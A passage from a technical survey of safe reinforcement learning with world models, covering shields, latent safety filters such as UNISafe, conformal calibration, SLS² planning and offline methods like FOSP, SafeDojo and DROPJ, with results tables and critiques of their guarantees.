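This keeps the chance of breaking the rule at any point in the episode below $\epsilon$ if the backup policy does so from every starting state, the allowances $\epsilon_t$ add up to at most $\epsilon$, and the shield's check is always right. The proof omits the risk that the backup policy breaks the rule before the shield accepts its first action. That risk may be close to $\epsilon$, so the argument only supports a bound of $2\epsilon$. For learned dynamics, RECREG also assumes that any danger shows up within a fixed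 number of steps, as when a car too close to an obstacle to brake in time soon hits it.

The risk allowed at each step becomes tiny in long episodes. A 5% risk spread evenly over 1,000 steps leaves 0.00005 per step. Checking a limit that small by sampling, with $\delta=0.01$ and the bound for learned models, would take more than four billion rollouts per decision.

The image-based version, DEEP-RECREG, therefore treats $\epsilon_t$ as a tunable setting. In the Atari game Seaquest, it is 0.01 per step for episodes of up to 27,000 steps. These allowances can add up to 270, which sets no useful limit on a probability because a probability can't exceed 1. Goodall and Belardinelli say that choosing $\epsilon_t$ freely gives up the formal guarantee. In small environments with countable states, where the theory applies more directly, RECREG met its safety target in almost all cases over ten seeds.

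RECREG also handles rules that depend on the past. One Seaquest rule requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, so the agent can't tell from a single screen whether it is about to break the rule. DEEP-RECREG relies on the world model's recurrent state to track the steps. Over five seeds, it got more reward than DreamerV3, the augmented Lagrangian and AMBS under both this rule and a simpler one, with a low violation rate. The simpler rule is a weak test because it nearly coincides with good play, and even unconstrained DreamerV3 seldom broke it.

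The Safety Gym comparison again uses 64×64 images from a camera on the front of the robot. These are the results for PointGoal1.

| Agent | Return | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 22.2 | 0.0562 |
| DreamerV3 with augmented Lagrangian | 19.1 | 0.0111 |
| AMBS | 16.7 | 0.0038 |
| DEEP-RECREG | 17.3 | 0.0050 |

If the rates are per step, they correspond to about 56, 11, 4 and 5 violations in a 1,000-step episode. AMBS had about a third as many violations as the Lagrangian agent, but its return was 13% lower. DEEP-RECREG should intervene less often than AMBS, which would fit its slightly higher return and violation rate. But the returns differ by only 0.6, and the confidence interval for AMBS on this task in the 2024 experiments was more than three points either way, so this task provides little evidence that checking the backup policy works better.

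The comparison with the Lagrangian agent also partly reflects different goals. The shields are designed to avoid every violation, while the usual Safety Gym limit allows 25 per episode. All three agents with a safety mechanism stayed well below that limit, so none was using the allowance to earn more reward. Tuning the agents to the same violation rate and then comparing their returns would show which mechanism sacrifices less reward.

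## Latent safety filters: treating unfamiliar situations as hazards

AMBS and RECREG sample imagined futures at every decision to estimate the chance of a violation. Latent safety filters, which come from robotics, do most of their computation before the robot moves. In imagined rollouts, they learn a value for each latent state that indicates whether the robot can still avoid failure from there. They also learn a fallback policy that takes over when the value gets too low. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) introduced UNISafe, a filter that also counts situations the training data don't cover as failures.

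### States from which failure is certain

A car one metre from a wall at full speed hasn't crashed yet, but no amount of braking will save it. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a method from control theory, finds all such states. The designer supplies a margin function $\ell(s)$, which is negative in failure states and positive elsewhere. The value of a state is the lowest margin the system will ever reach if it acts as safely as it can:

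$$V(s)=\max_\pi\;\min_{t\ge0}\;\ell(s_t),\qquad s_0=s .$$

If $V(s)<0$, even the best policy ends in failure. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, call the set of these states the backward reachable set. The best policy serves as the fallback.

Exact solutions need known dynamics and a state of only a few numbers. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replaced the dynamics with a world model and the margin function with a classifier trained on labelled failures, so nobody has to write a formula for a spill or a toppled tower. (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, later let the user define the failure with an image at run time.) Their latent state has 544 numbers, far too many for an exact solution, so the filter learns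 $V$ by reinforcement learning in imagined rollouts. The target is

$$V(z_t)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t)+\gamma\min\big\{\ell(z_t),\;\max_a V(\hat z_{t+1})\big\}.$$

The discount $\gamma$ makes repeated updates converge, but it also reduces how far ahead the filter can detect an unavoidable failure. Suppose the margin is 1 until such a failure, when it drops to −1 and stays there. The formula then gives a value of $1-2\gamma^k$ at $k$ steps before the failure. With $\gamma=0.85$, this value is positive five steps ahead, so the failure looks avoidable. With $\gamma=0.9999$, it stays negative up to about 6,900 steps ahead. In the manipulation tasks, Seo and colleagues start training at 0.85 and raise the discount to 0.9999.

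At runtime, the filter checks each action that the task policy proposes. The robot executes the action if the predicted next latent state $z'$ has $V(z')>\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small safety margin, and otherwise executes the fallback action. The task policy can be anything, including a person with a remote control.

The reachability standard differs from a limit on expected cost. A robot that spends 20 of 1,000 steps inside hazards satisfies a cost limit of 25 but fails the reachability standard, because its lowest margin is negative. A robot that touches a hazard once also fails, and no later caution or extra reward makes up for it. This standard suits failures that end the task, such as a collapsed tower, better than it suits Safety Gym's hazards, which add to a robot's cost but don't end the task.

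The value function takes the worst case over time but, as Seo and colleagues acknowledge, averages over randomness. Suppose that a state leads to failure 40% of the time even with the best actions, and that the margin is 1 when the robot stays safe and −1 when it fails. The state's value is about $0.6-0.4=0.2$. This is above $\delta=0.1$, the threshold they use in one of their tasks, so the filter lets the robot enter that state.

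### How a world model hides a hazard

Seo and colleagues show the main weakness of such filters with a simulated car that has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The training data contain no drive into the rectangle. When the imagined car enters it, the model, which has only learned to produce states like those in its data, predicts that the car is somewhere else, in a safe place. The failure classifier then detects no failure, and $V$ learns that driving into the rectangle is harmless. The fallback policy, which favors high values, may even steer the car into it.

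Checking whether the predicted state looks unfamiliar doesn't help much, because the prediction is familiar by construction. The data lack the combination of state and action that led to that prediction. In one test, a filter that judged familiarity from the latent state alone recognised 56% of the unsafe states, while the same method applied to state and action together recognised 87%.

UNISafe therefore computes an uncertainty $u_{t+1}=D(z_t,a_t)$ for every transition and adds it to the latent state. The new margin is

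$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

which is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. Reachability analysis needs a margin that depends only on the current state, and the same latent state can follow from an ordinary movement or from an impossible jump. With $u$ included, these become two different states.

The imagined drive into the rectangle now gets a negative margin at the moment of the jump. Because $V$ uses the minimum margin over time, later states that look safe can't cancel it, and $V$ becomes negative wherever the car can no longer turn away. The fallback policy learns to turn earlier. ActSafe adds disagreement to the predicted cost, so a policy can accept some disagreement by keeping the predicted cost low elsewhere, whereas UNISafe forbids any transition above the threshold.

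In the implementation, the uncertainty only changes the margins that the value network trains on, and the network doesn't take $u$ as an input. At run time, the filter checks $D$ for the proposed action separately and overrides the action if the uncertainty is too high or the value is too low.

### Measuring disagreement without counting noise

Seo and colleagues first train one world model and freeze it. They then train an ensemble of five small networks (ten in the car experiment) to predict the next latent state, each as a Gaussian with its own mean and variance. ActSafe instead trains an ensemble of RSSMs. Seo and colleagues argue against this because an RSSM learns its latent space and its dynamics together, so the prediction target keeps changing during training. In their car experiment, the RSSM ensemble had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states)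 of 0.91, compared with 0.94 for the separate networks. They acknowledge that the separate networks may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty.

The uncertainty score is the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which subtracts the average entropy of the members' predictions from the entropy of their mixture. With Gaussians it has a closed form:

$$D=-\log\Big[\frac1{K^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathfrak D_{ij}\Big]+\frac1K\sum_i\log\mathfrak D_{ii},\qquad \mathfrak D_{ij}=|\Phi|^{-1/2}e^{-\frac12\Delta^\top\Phi^{-1}\Delta},$$

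where $\Delta$ is the difference between two members' means and $\Phi$ the sum of their covariances. Take two members predicting a single number, with means 2 apart. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the score is 0.38. If both have a standard deviation of 2, it drops to 0.12, because a gap of that size matters less when the outcome is noisy anyway. The variance of the two means would be the same in both cases. Members with the same mean and the same spread score zero, however noisy the outcome.

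The formula mostly measures disagreement about means. Two members that agree on the mean but differ tenfold in their standard deviations get a score of −0.09, lower than if they agreed completely.

### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

Seo and colleagues set the threshold $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction on recorded trajectories held out from training. Consecutive steps of a trajectory depend on each other, so each trajectory gets one score, the $(1-\alpha_{\text{trans}})$-quantile of its uncertainties. With $N$ calibration trajectories, $\epsilon$ is the $\lceil(1-\alpha_{\text{cal}})(N+1)\rceil$-th smallest score.

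Suppose nine trajectories have the scores 0.31, 0.35, 0.38, 0.40, 0.44, 0.47, 0.52, 0.60 and 0.95, and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}=0.2$. The rank is $0.8\times10=8$, so $\epsilon=0.60$. If a tenth trajectory comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It exceeds 0.60 only if it ranks in the top two, which happens at most 20% of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution. With $\alpha_{\text{cal}}=0.05$, the rank would be 10, but there are only nine scores. A 5% level needs at least 19 trajectories.

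In the real-robot experiment, Seo and colleagues used 30 calibration trajectories and set both levels to 0.1. Under several conditions, this guarantees with a probability of at least 90% that at least 90% of the transitions in a new trajectory stay under the threshold.

- The new trajectory must be exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning that their order carries no information. A filter that overrides actions changes the trajectories, so this fails to some degree as soon as the filter intervenes.
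- The probability averages over possible calibration sets. With 30 trajectories, about one set in 23 would give a threshold that covers less than 80% of new trajectories.
- It applies only to familiar trajectories. It limits false alarms and gives no bound on how many dangerous transitions stay under the threshold.

The last condition matters most for safety. Nobody can calibrate the threshold on situations missing from the data, so experiments are needed to test whether it catches them.

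### Car, blocks and Jenga

In the car task, the training data contained 1,000 safe trajectories and no failures. UNISafe's value function correctly identified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. The calibrated threshold worked well, but a threshold set too high would miss many more unsafe states: raising it by 0.3 reduced the share identified to 43%. During training, Seo and colleagues also used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the map, which a camera-based robot couldn't do.

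They then varied how much the data covered an obstacle in the middle of the map by adding random drives to 1,000 careful ones. They compared their filter with one that doesn't use uncertainty, which they call LatentSafe. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Random drives added | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentSafe | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
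| UNISafe | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The uncertainty helps only when failures are scarce in the data. With 500 random drives, about 7% of the data were failures. Collecting that many failures is easy in a simulator but expensive on a real robot.

In a harder simulation, a Franka robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one, using two cameras. Seo and colleagues trained the filters on 3,000 recorded trajectories and ran them from 1,000 random starts. They tested two task policies, a DreamerV3 agent and a diffusion policy trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations. They also added a harder version of the task that varied the blocks' size, weight and friction.

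| Blocks | Task policy | Failures, no filter | Failures, LatentSafe | Failures, UNISafe | Unfinished, UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | DreamerV3 | 41% | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Standard | Diffusion | 44% | 51% | 15% | 28% |
| Varied | DreamerV3 | 52% | 49% | 22% | 14% |
| Varied | Diffusion | 58% | 62% | 31% | 31% |

UNISafe cut failures by roughly half or more and raised the rate of safe successes in every row. LatentSafe made results worse with the diffusion policy, probably because its fallback policy proposes unfamiliar actions and overrates their safety, so each override adds risk. UNISafe intervened far more often than LatentSafe, overriding about 38% of steps in the first row compared with 7%.

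Seo and colleagues write that UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of all the methods on the standard blocks, but a variant that scored uncertainty by the variance of the ensemble members' means had a lower rate, 18%. That variant left 28% of the attempts unfinished, so it was safer mainly because it did less. The comparison supports separating ignorance from noise to keep the robot working.

The filter also prevented many failures that penalizing uncertainty during training did not. A task policy trained on recorded data with such a penalty failed in 63% of attempts on the standard blocks and 95% on the varied ones. Adding UNISafe cut these failure rates to 26% and 36%.

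The hardware test used a Franka arm playing Jenga, with 720 training trajectories, 90 of them failures. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had collapsed the tower, this time with a filter running. The tower still fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with LatentSafe, even though they gave LatentSafe a stricter threshold. Replaying known failures shows how many a filter prevents but not how often it blocks safe moves. The only evidence on that is a demonstration in which a person controlling the arm could tilt and pull blocks freely. The blocks also started in nearly the same arrangement every time.

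If even the fallback action has an uncertainty above $\epsilon$, UNISafe stops the robot. The robot kept working when the target block changed colour, and stopped when the scene looked very different from the training data. Stopping is a reasonable last resort for a robot arm beside a table, but not for a car in traffic.

### When the models agree and are wrong

Disagreement among ensemble members reveals a lack of data but not a change in the environment. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery patch to the car task, on which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. All the ensemble members had learned the old speed, so they kept agreeing, and UNISafe's score stayed below its threshold until the car hit the obstacle.

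Long rollouts have a related problem. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that RSSM rollouts starting in unfamiliar states tend to drift back to familiar ones. Disagreement then falls while the gap between the rollout and reality grows. UNISafe is partly protected because a single flagged transition makes the value negative, but it would miss a rollout that drifts gradually with every step under the threshold.

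Cao and Bansal instead measure the error directly. At each step, they compare the latent state the model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the new image. They then take the lowest value of $V$ within a ball around the next prediction. They adjust the ball's radius to recent errors, aiming for one in five to fall outside. Each error outside the ball lowers an internal setting by 0.04, which widens the ball, and each error inside raises it by 0.01, so the changes cancel out at the target rate.

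On a real Franka arm tipping a tomato into a bin, Cao and Bansal's filter rescued about twice as many failing runs as the best competing filter when the images arrived late. In simulation with altered timing or delayed images, UNISafe had fewer failures than Cao and Bansal's filter but often stalled. Cao and Bansal's guarantee is weak because, over a 100-step run with the hardware settings, it allows up to 62% of the errors to fall outside the ball, and even that bound holds only with 75% probability. Their filter also can't react until it detects an error.

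Neither kind of signal helps if the latent state leaves out the hazard. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) had a planner steer a ball through a maze with a block in it. They set the threshold at the 11th smallest danger score among 598 recorded hazards, so the filter misses a new hazard at most 2% of the time. UNISafe lacks this guarantee because it calibrates on familiar data instead of hazards.

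They compared a filter on the world model's own latent state with one that had a separate image encoder trained only on safety labels.

| Latent state | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The world model had discarded information about the block. Its filter still met the 2% target because most hazards were walls, which it could avoid using the ball's position. A conformal guarantee is an average over the kinds of hazard in the calibration data, so a filter can perform much worse on a rare kind. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training barely helped. A Dreamer model might have kept more information about the block because, unlike this world model, it is trained to reconstruct images.

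### Planning with error bounds: Pixels to Proofs

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, June 2026) builds the safety constraint into the planner, instead of using a filter to correct a task policy that may not account for safety. Its method, SLS², encodes each image into a few numbers (5 or 12 in the safety tests) and adds the change since the previous image to form the state $s_k$. A small deterministic network $f$ predicts the next state.

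To bound the world model's prediction errors, they compute the one-step error $e$ on calibration transitions and score it as $e^\top\Sigma^{-1}e$, where the matrix $\Sigma$ describes the typical shape of the errors. For a plan of $T$ steps and an allowed failure probability $\delta$, conformal calibration picks a bound $q$ that each error's score has at most a $\delta/T$ chance of exceeding. At each step, the errors with scores of at most $q$ form an ellipsoid.

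The planner uses system level synthesis to choose a trajectory together with feedback rules that correct deviations from it. It also computes a tube around the trajectory that contains every state the errors could lead to. Feedback keeps the tube narrow. If each error is at most 0.1 and deviations grow by 20% per step, the tube is 0.74 wide on each side after five steps. If feedback instead halves every deviation at each step, the tube is 0.19 wide on each side.

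A classifier trained on images of violations marks the unsafe region, and conformal calibration on further violations shifts the region's boundary to the safe side. The planner keeps the whole tube outside that region and inside an ellipsoid that contains 90% of the calibration states.

Under several assumptions, Nath and colleagues prove that the real latent states stay in the tube for all $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof adds up the failure probabilities of the steps, so with $\delta=0.1$ and ten steps, each step can have at most a 1% chance of failure.

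The errors met while planning must be exchangeable with the calibration errors. But the calibration data come from expert demonstrations, while a planner picks its own actions, including some that look good only because of model errors. The calibration data also come from the same expert rollouts used to train the model, according to the appendix. If any transitions were used for both, the measured errors are too small.

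The theorem also assumes that the feedback rules work for a linear approximation of $f$ around the plan. The latent dynamics are nonlinear, and the error ellipsoids don't account for the approximation error. The proof is therefore incomplete unless this error is negligible or the ellipsoids are enlarged to cover it.

The guarantee covers one plan, not an episode of many plans, and it applies only to latent states. Real safety also depends on the classifier, which has its own error rate. For the rope task described below, Nath and colleagues set the calibration level to 0.4. If 0.4 is $\delta$ for the whole plan, the guaranteed probability is only 60%. If it is the level for each of ten steps, the levels sum to more than 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

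The results are much better than these bounds. In simulation, a two-joint arm had to avoid a range of angles (Reacher), a robot had to move a cube without lifting it above 9 cm, and two arms had to carry a rope over an obstacle. The table gives the share of runs that were both safe and successful, out of about 35 per task.

| Task | SLS² | Same constraints, no tubes | Reachability filter | No constraints |
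|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0% |
| Cube | 94% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Rope | 89% | 61% | 37% | 54% |

The comparison without tubes is the most informative because it uses the same model, classifier and planner as SLS². On the cube and rope tasks, allowing for model error accounted for most of the difference. The reachability filter is Nath and colleagues' own implementation of the version without uncertainty. It did worse on the rope task than using no safety mechanism, which suggests that its value function was badly trained. Nath and colleagues didn't compare SLS² with UNISafe.

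In all these tasks, the cameras show the whole scene. The state contains information from only two images, so SLS² cannot retain information about a hazard that has left the picture, whereas an RSSM can. Planning took between 0.36 and 0.65 seconds per step. Two real arms also moved a rope to match goal images, but that test used the planner without the tubes and the safety constraint.

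## Training from recorded data instead of live trial and error

UNISafe and SLS² learn about danger from recordings, and recordings can train the task policy as well. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent fits a world model to a fixed set of recordings and practises in imagined rollouts, without acting in the environment during training. LAMBDA, Safe SLAC and SafeDreamer, by contrast, have to drive into hazards to learn the penalty for them, and even ActSafe starts with 200,000 steps of data collection without a cost penalty. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists healthcare, autonomous driving and industrial control as fields where live exploration may be too expensive, dangerous or unethical.

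Four systems train from images in this way. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) trains navigating robots and a robot arm on recordings and then continues training them live. *VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a car in simulated traffic. *SafeDojo* (2026) improves a vision-language-action policy, a large network that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. DROPJ, described in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), trains a racing car using a reward learned from a person's judgements.

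### What happens where the recordings stop

If a live agent's model wrongly predicts that a gap between two vases is clear, the robot drives in, hits a vase and adds the collision to its data. An offline agent never tries the gap during training, so its policy keeps the imagined shortcut. The *World Models* survey calls this model exploitation.

Offline methods therefore often add a second constraint to the cost limit. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes the usual form:

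$$\max_\pi\;V_r^\pi(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi(s)\le d,\qquad D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\le\epsilon .$$

$V_r^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ are the discounted future reward and cost, $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy that produced the recordings, and $D$ measures how far the new policy differs from $\pi_\beta$. The cost limit depends on the constraint on $D$, because a cost critic's estimates are only guesses for actions that no recording contains.

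Another remedy is MOPO's penalty for model uncertainty. MOPO subtracts the penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, from the reward, while ActSafe applies it to the cost. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested several values of $\lambda$ on a simulated four-legged robot. Without a penalty, the policy earned more imagined reward but visited more uncertain states. A larger penalty lowered the imagined reward and brought it closer to what the robot earned in the simulator. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) argues that generative models can be confident far from their data, so the penalty may be small where it matters most.

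None of the four systems uses the world model's epistemic uncertainty to make its policy more cautious. Cao and colleagues added an ensemble penalty to DreamerV3, one of their baselines, but after offline training its policy still had a cost of 82 per episode on PointGoal1 and 367 on PointGoal2. A penalty for uncertainty doesn't discourage a robot from crossing a hazard that the model predicts well.

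FOSP instead keeps its policy close to the recordings. The policy learns by imitating recorded actions, each with the weight

$$w=u(s)\,e^{\beta A^r(s,a)}+\big(1-u(s)\big)\,e^{-\beta A^c(s,a)} .$$

$A^r$ and $A^c$ are the extra reward and cost that the action brings compared with the state's estimated value, $\beta$ is 10, and $u(s)$ is the estimated probability that no unsafe step will follow. Suppose a recorded action brings 0.1 more reward and 0.1 more cost. Its weight is about 2.5 when $u=0.9$ and 0.6 when $u=0.1$, while an action with no extra reward or cost has a weight of 1. The policy therefore shifts from pursuing reward to avoiding cost as $u(s)$ falls.

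Cao and colleagues first define $u$ in FOSP as the probability of a violation and later as the probability of no violation. Their printed training rule appears to fit the first definition, but the weights are correct only with the second, so anyone reimplementing FOSP should check which definition their code uses.

FOSP also estimates cost mildly pessimistically. It learns state values with a loss that weights underestimates four times as heavily as overestimates. If half the actions from a state lead to a future cost of 10 and half to zero, the estimate is 8 instead of 5. This guards against bad actions but not against missing data, because the spread in costs comes from differences between actions, and the model could be wrong about all of them.

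### Recordings without accidents

An agent trained offline still needs examples of unsafe behavior. Cao and colleagues varied the mix of safe and unsafe recordings for PointGoal2. When all the recordings were safe, the policy earned a high reward but incurred a high safety cost, because the world model had no unsafe steps to learn from and predicted zero cost everywhere. When all of them were unsafe, the model predicted danger so often that the policy stopped pursuing the goal. Mixing in recordings of random driving reduced both problems.

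With offline training, the accidents happen earlier, while the data is being collected. FOSP's standard dataset for each simulated task has 600 trajectories, 200 each from a SafeDreamer agent, a DreamerV3 agent with no cost limit and a random policy. The first two agents trained live for 1.5 million steps on each task, and the comparison between FOSP and agents that train live excludes those steps. For the real robot arm, a person steered 200 trajectories by hand, and the arm hit an obstacle in 50 of them.

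The collisions in SafeDojo's training data happened in simulation, where each group of four tasks has 750 trajectories with collisions and 750 without. The real-robot data consists of only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. Training one policy with SafeVLA, a competing method that learns by trial and error, involved 4,282 unsafe trajectories.

DROPJ trains its world model on 600 episodes of a person playing the racing game, mostly driving carefully but sometimes leaving the road on purpose. For real machines, Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest staging mild failures, such as letting a vehicle roll gently into foam barriers or having a robot drop plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. This works only if the mild failure looks enough like the dangerous one for the model to generalize from one to the other.

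### Where the cost comes from and what enforces the limit

SafeDojo learns its cost from the simulator's record of contacts. Its world model is Wan2.2, a 14-billion-parameter video generator fine-tuned to predict eight frames from eight planned arm movements. A small network predicts the probability of contact at each step from the model's current latent state and the planned movements. A second network scores the predicted frames for task success.

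SafeDojo sets the cost of an imagined trajectory to the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so a brief collision still counts in a long trajectory. For example, if 16 steps of a 240-step trajectory have a contact probability of 0.9 and the rest are near zero, the cost is 0.9, while the average over all steps would be 0.06. The cost limit is 0.2, which allows about three steps of certain contact.

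To improve the policy, SafeDojo generates 16 imagined trajectories from the same image and instruction and standardises their rewards and costs within the group. It then reinforces those that score high on reward minus a Lagrange multiplier times cost, and updates the multiplier from the group's average cost. But training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, so the multiplier's starting value matters a lot. On one task, the policy succeeded without a collision in 38% of episodes when the multiplier started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. The designer therefore still had to tune the penalty by hand.

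VLM-SAFE uses two danger signals. One is a cost from the simulator that combines collision risk, time to collision, closeness to other vehicles and lane departure. The other is a safety score that a vision-language model, Qwen-VL-8B, gives each recorded front-camera image. Its instructions set the score at 1.0 for an empty highway, 0.3 for a red light and 0.1 or less for an imminent crash. The score is meant to capture dangers that are hard to write into a cost function, such as children crossing near a stopped school bus. The world model learns to predict the score, so the car doesn't need the vision-language model while driving. The policy's input is an overhead picture with the planned route and the other drivers' intentions drawn in, not the front-camera image.

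The vision-language model's scores generally fell as the simulator's cost rose, but they could stay high when a crash was imminent or already happening. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limitations, the lack of a rear view, and recordings by expert agents that rarely crash. They capped the score in these states at 0.4, the value their scale gives to a yellow light or a car ahead slowing down fast. The simulator's cost triggers the cap, so the simulator was needed to correct the scores in the most dangerous situations.

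The predicted score $\alpha(s)$ then scales the weight with which the policy imitates a recorded action:

$$\tilde w=\big(\epsilon+(1-\epsilon)\,\alpha(s)\big)\,e^{\beta A^r(s,a)} .$$

In a dangerous state, the policy learns less from every action, but actions with higher rewards still get higher weights. Only the cost penalty could steer the policy towards braking rather than accelerating there. As printed, the penalty depends on the recorded state and the cost critic but not on what the policy does, so it has no gradient with respect to the policy. Unless the code differs from the paper, VLM-SAFE's cost limit doesn't constrain the policy directly. FOSP's printed penalty has the same problem, but cost still affects FOSP's policy through $A^c$ in the imitation weights.

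DROPJ does without a reward function or a cost function. A person drives for ten episodes of about 30 seconds inside the learned simulator, then compares 500 pairs of short clips from these drives. If only one clip is safe, it gets a label of 1. If both are safe, the clip that the person prefers gets 0.75. The reward model predicts the probability that the person prefers the first clip as

$$p=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}},$$

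where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. A label of 0.75 is a perfect fit when the totals differ by $\ln 3\approx1.1$. No finite difference fits a label of 1 perfectly, so training keeps pushing unsafe clips further down.

When the car drives, a planner imagines random action sequences and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Kazantzidis and colleagues prove that safety labels influence the reward model more strongly when its predictions are uncertain. They present this as proof that the labels prioritise safety, but it doesn't limit how often the car leaves the road, because the planner adds up rewards and can still choose a sequence with a brief unsafe step if it makes enough progress.

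### Violations in training and at deployment

Kazantzidis and colleagues report no unsafe states during DROPJ's training, while an agent that learned the same game live spent about 50,000 steps on the grass. DROPJ's count is zero because the car never moves during training, so an offline agent that learned to drive off the road would also have a count of zero. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends testing such policies physically instead of judging them by their imagined return alone. The table gives the results from running the trained policies.

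| System and test | Harm when the policy acts | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| FOSP, five simulated tasks, offline training only | cost of 1.4 to 18.1 per episode | reward of 4.0 to 18.7 |
| FOSP, the same tasks after live fine-tuning | cost of 0.07 to 2.1 per episode | reward of 13.2 to 21.5 |
| FOSP, real arm, before fine-tuning | collisions in 50–60% of tests | 20–40% success |
| FOSP, real arm, after fine-tuning | collisions in 20–30% of tests | 50–65% success |
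| VLM-SAFE, simulated traffic | cost of 1.8 to 42 per episode | 1–52% of routes completed |
| SafeDojo, simulated arm, obstacles as in training | collisions in 27% of episodes | 64.5% success |
| SafeDojo, real arms | contact in 3 of 38 successful trials | 76% success |
| DROPJ, racing game | no steps on the grass in one set of tests | return of 2,086, against about 2,800 for the live agent |

After offline training on the same recordings, FOSP had higher rewards than SafeDreamer on all five tasks and similar costs. FOSP's highest cost was 18.1, on PointPush1, where SafeDreamer's was 17.8. Both are under the usual limit of 25, but FOSP's target is zero.

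Fine-tuning lowered FOSP's costs, but it took 500,000 live steps. On PointGoal1, the cost rose from 1.5 to 3.4 before falling to 0.2. Returning to live data addresses a weakness of offline training, because a fixed learned simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits (*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, 2026).

To limit harm during fine-tuning, FOSP freezes the offline policy and trains a new one alongside it. Each policy proposes an action, which is scored on its balance of estimated reward and cost, and the agent is more likely to choose the higher-scoring one. With the printed settings, this choice is nearly random. The scores range from about −1 to 1 and are divided by a temperature of 10, so the agent chooses the higher-scoring action at most 55% of the time. If 10 is meant to multiply the scores instead, a difference of 0.1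 gives that action a 73% chance.

The arm's test tasks had obstacles or targets with new shapes, or more obstacles than in the recordings. Each result in the arm's table comes from 20 tests per task. Cao and colleagues write in their appendix that FOSP can learn these tasks without violating the constraint, but they report collisions in 40–45% of tests during fine-tuning.

VLM-SAFE had a lower average cost than FOSP on five of six driving tasks, but every difference was smaller than the variation between runs. VLM-SAFE completed 1% of routes on the navigation task and 8% at roundabouts. On right turns, it completed 19% of routes at a cost of 2.8, while a policy that only imitated the recordings completed 41% at a cost of 2.2. If the cost limit of 10 applies to a whole episode, VLM-SAFE and every baseline exceeded it on the four-lane and navigation tasks.

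SafeDojo completed its simulated tasks without a collision in 53% of episodes, compared with 45% for SafeVLA. Most of the improvement came from completing more tasks, as the average collision rate over the 16 tasks was 27% for SafeDojo and 29% for SafeVLA. With obstacles in new positions, the two completed tasks without a collision at the same rate, and SafeDojo collided slightly more often, in 26% of episodes compared with 24%. SafeDojo trained a separate policy for each task.

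The predicted cost was a poor guide to these collisions. On the task used to tune the multiplier, the predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit, yet the arm touched an obstacle in 28% of simulator episodes. The *SafeDojo* paper acknowledges that meeting the limit in imagination does not establish safety at deployment.

In 50 trials on the real arms, SafeDojo completed the task without touching the obstacle 35 times, while the next best method, SafeVLA, did so 18 times. The results do not include collisions in failed trials, so the true collision rate could be higher than the table suggests.

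DROPJ's grass-free result comes from ten test episodes of a model trained on a second person's answers. With the first person's answers, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than versions trained on preferences without safety labels, but it also entered turns more slowly and had a lower return. DROPJ still worked when 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips were wrong, but it failed when more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

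Kazantzidis and colleagues also added potholes and other cars to the track. They could make the car avoid one hazard by giving it a higher weight in the labels, but the car then often got worse at avoiding another. When potholes had the higher weight, the car kept well clear of them but drove on the grass more often.

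## What the uncertainty estimates add

Safe SLAC, SafeDreamer and FOSP train without estimating what their world models have yet to learn, while LAMBDA, ActSafe and UNISafe use extra computation to estimate it. The best evidence on what this estimate adds comes from experiments that remove it, or change how it is used, and keep the rest of the agent the same. Some of the most detailed of these experiments did not use camera images. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) introduces SPOWL, an agent that receives body-sensor and lidar readings as a list of numbers and plans in a learned latent model.

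| Agent | Source of epistemic uncertainty | Where it enters | How the agent limits cost or failures |
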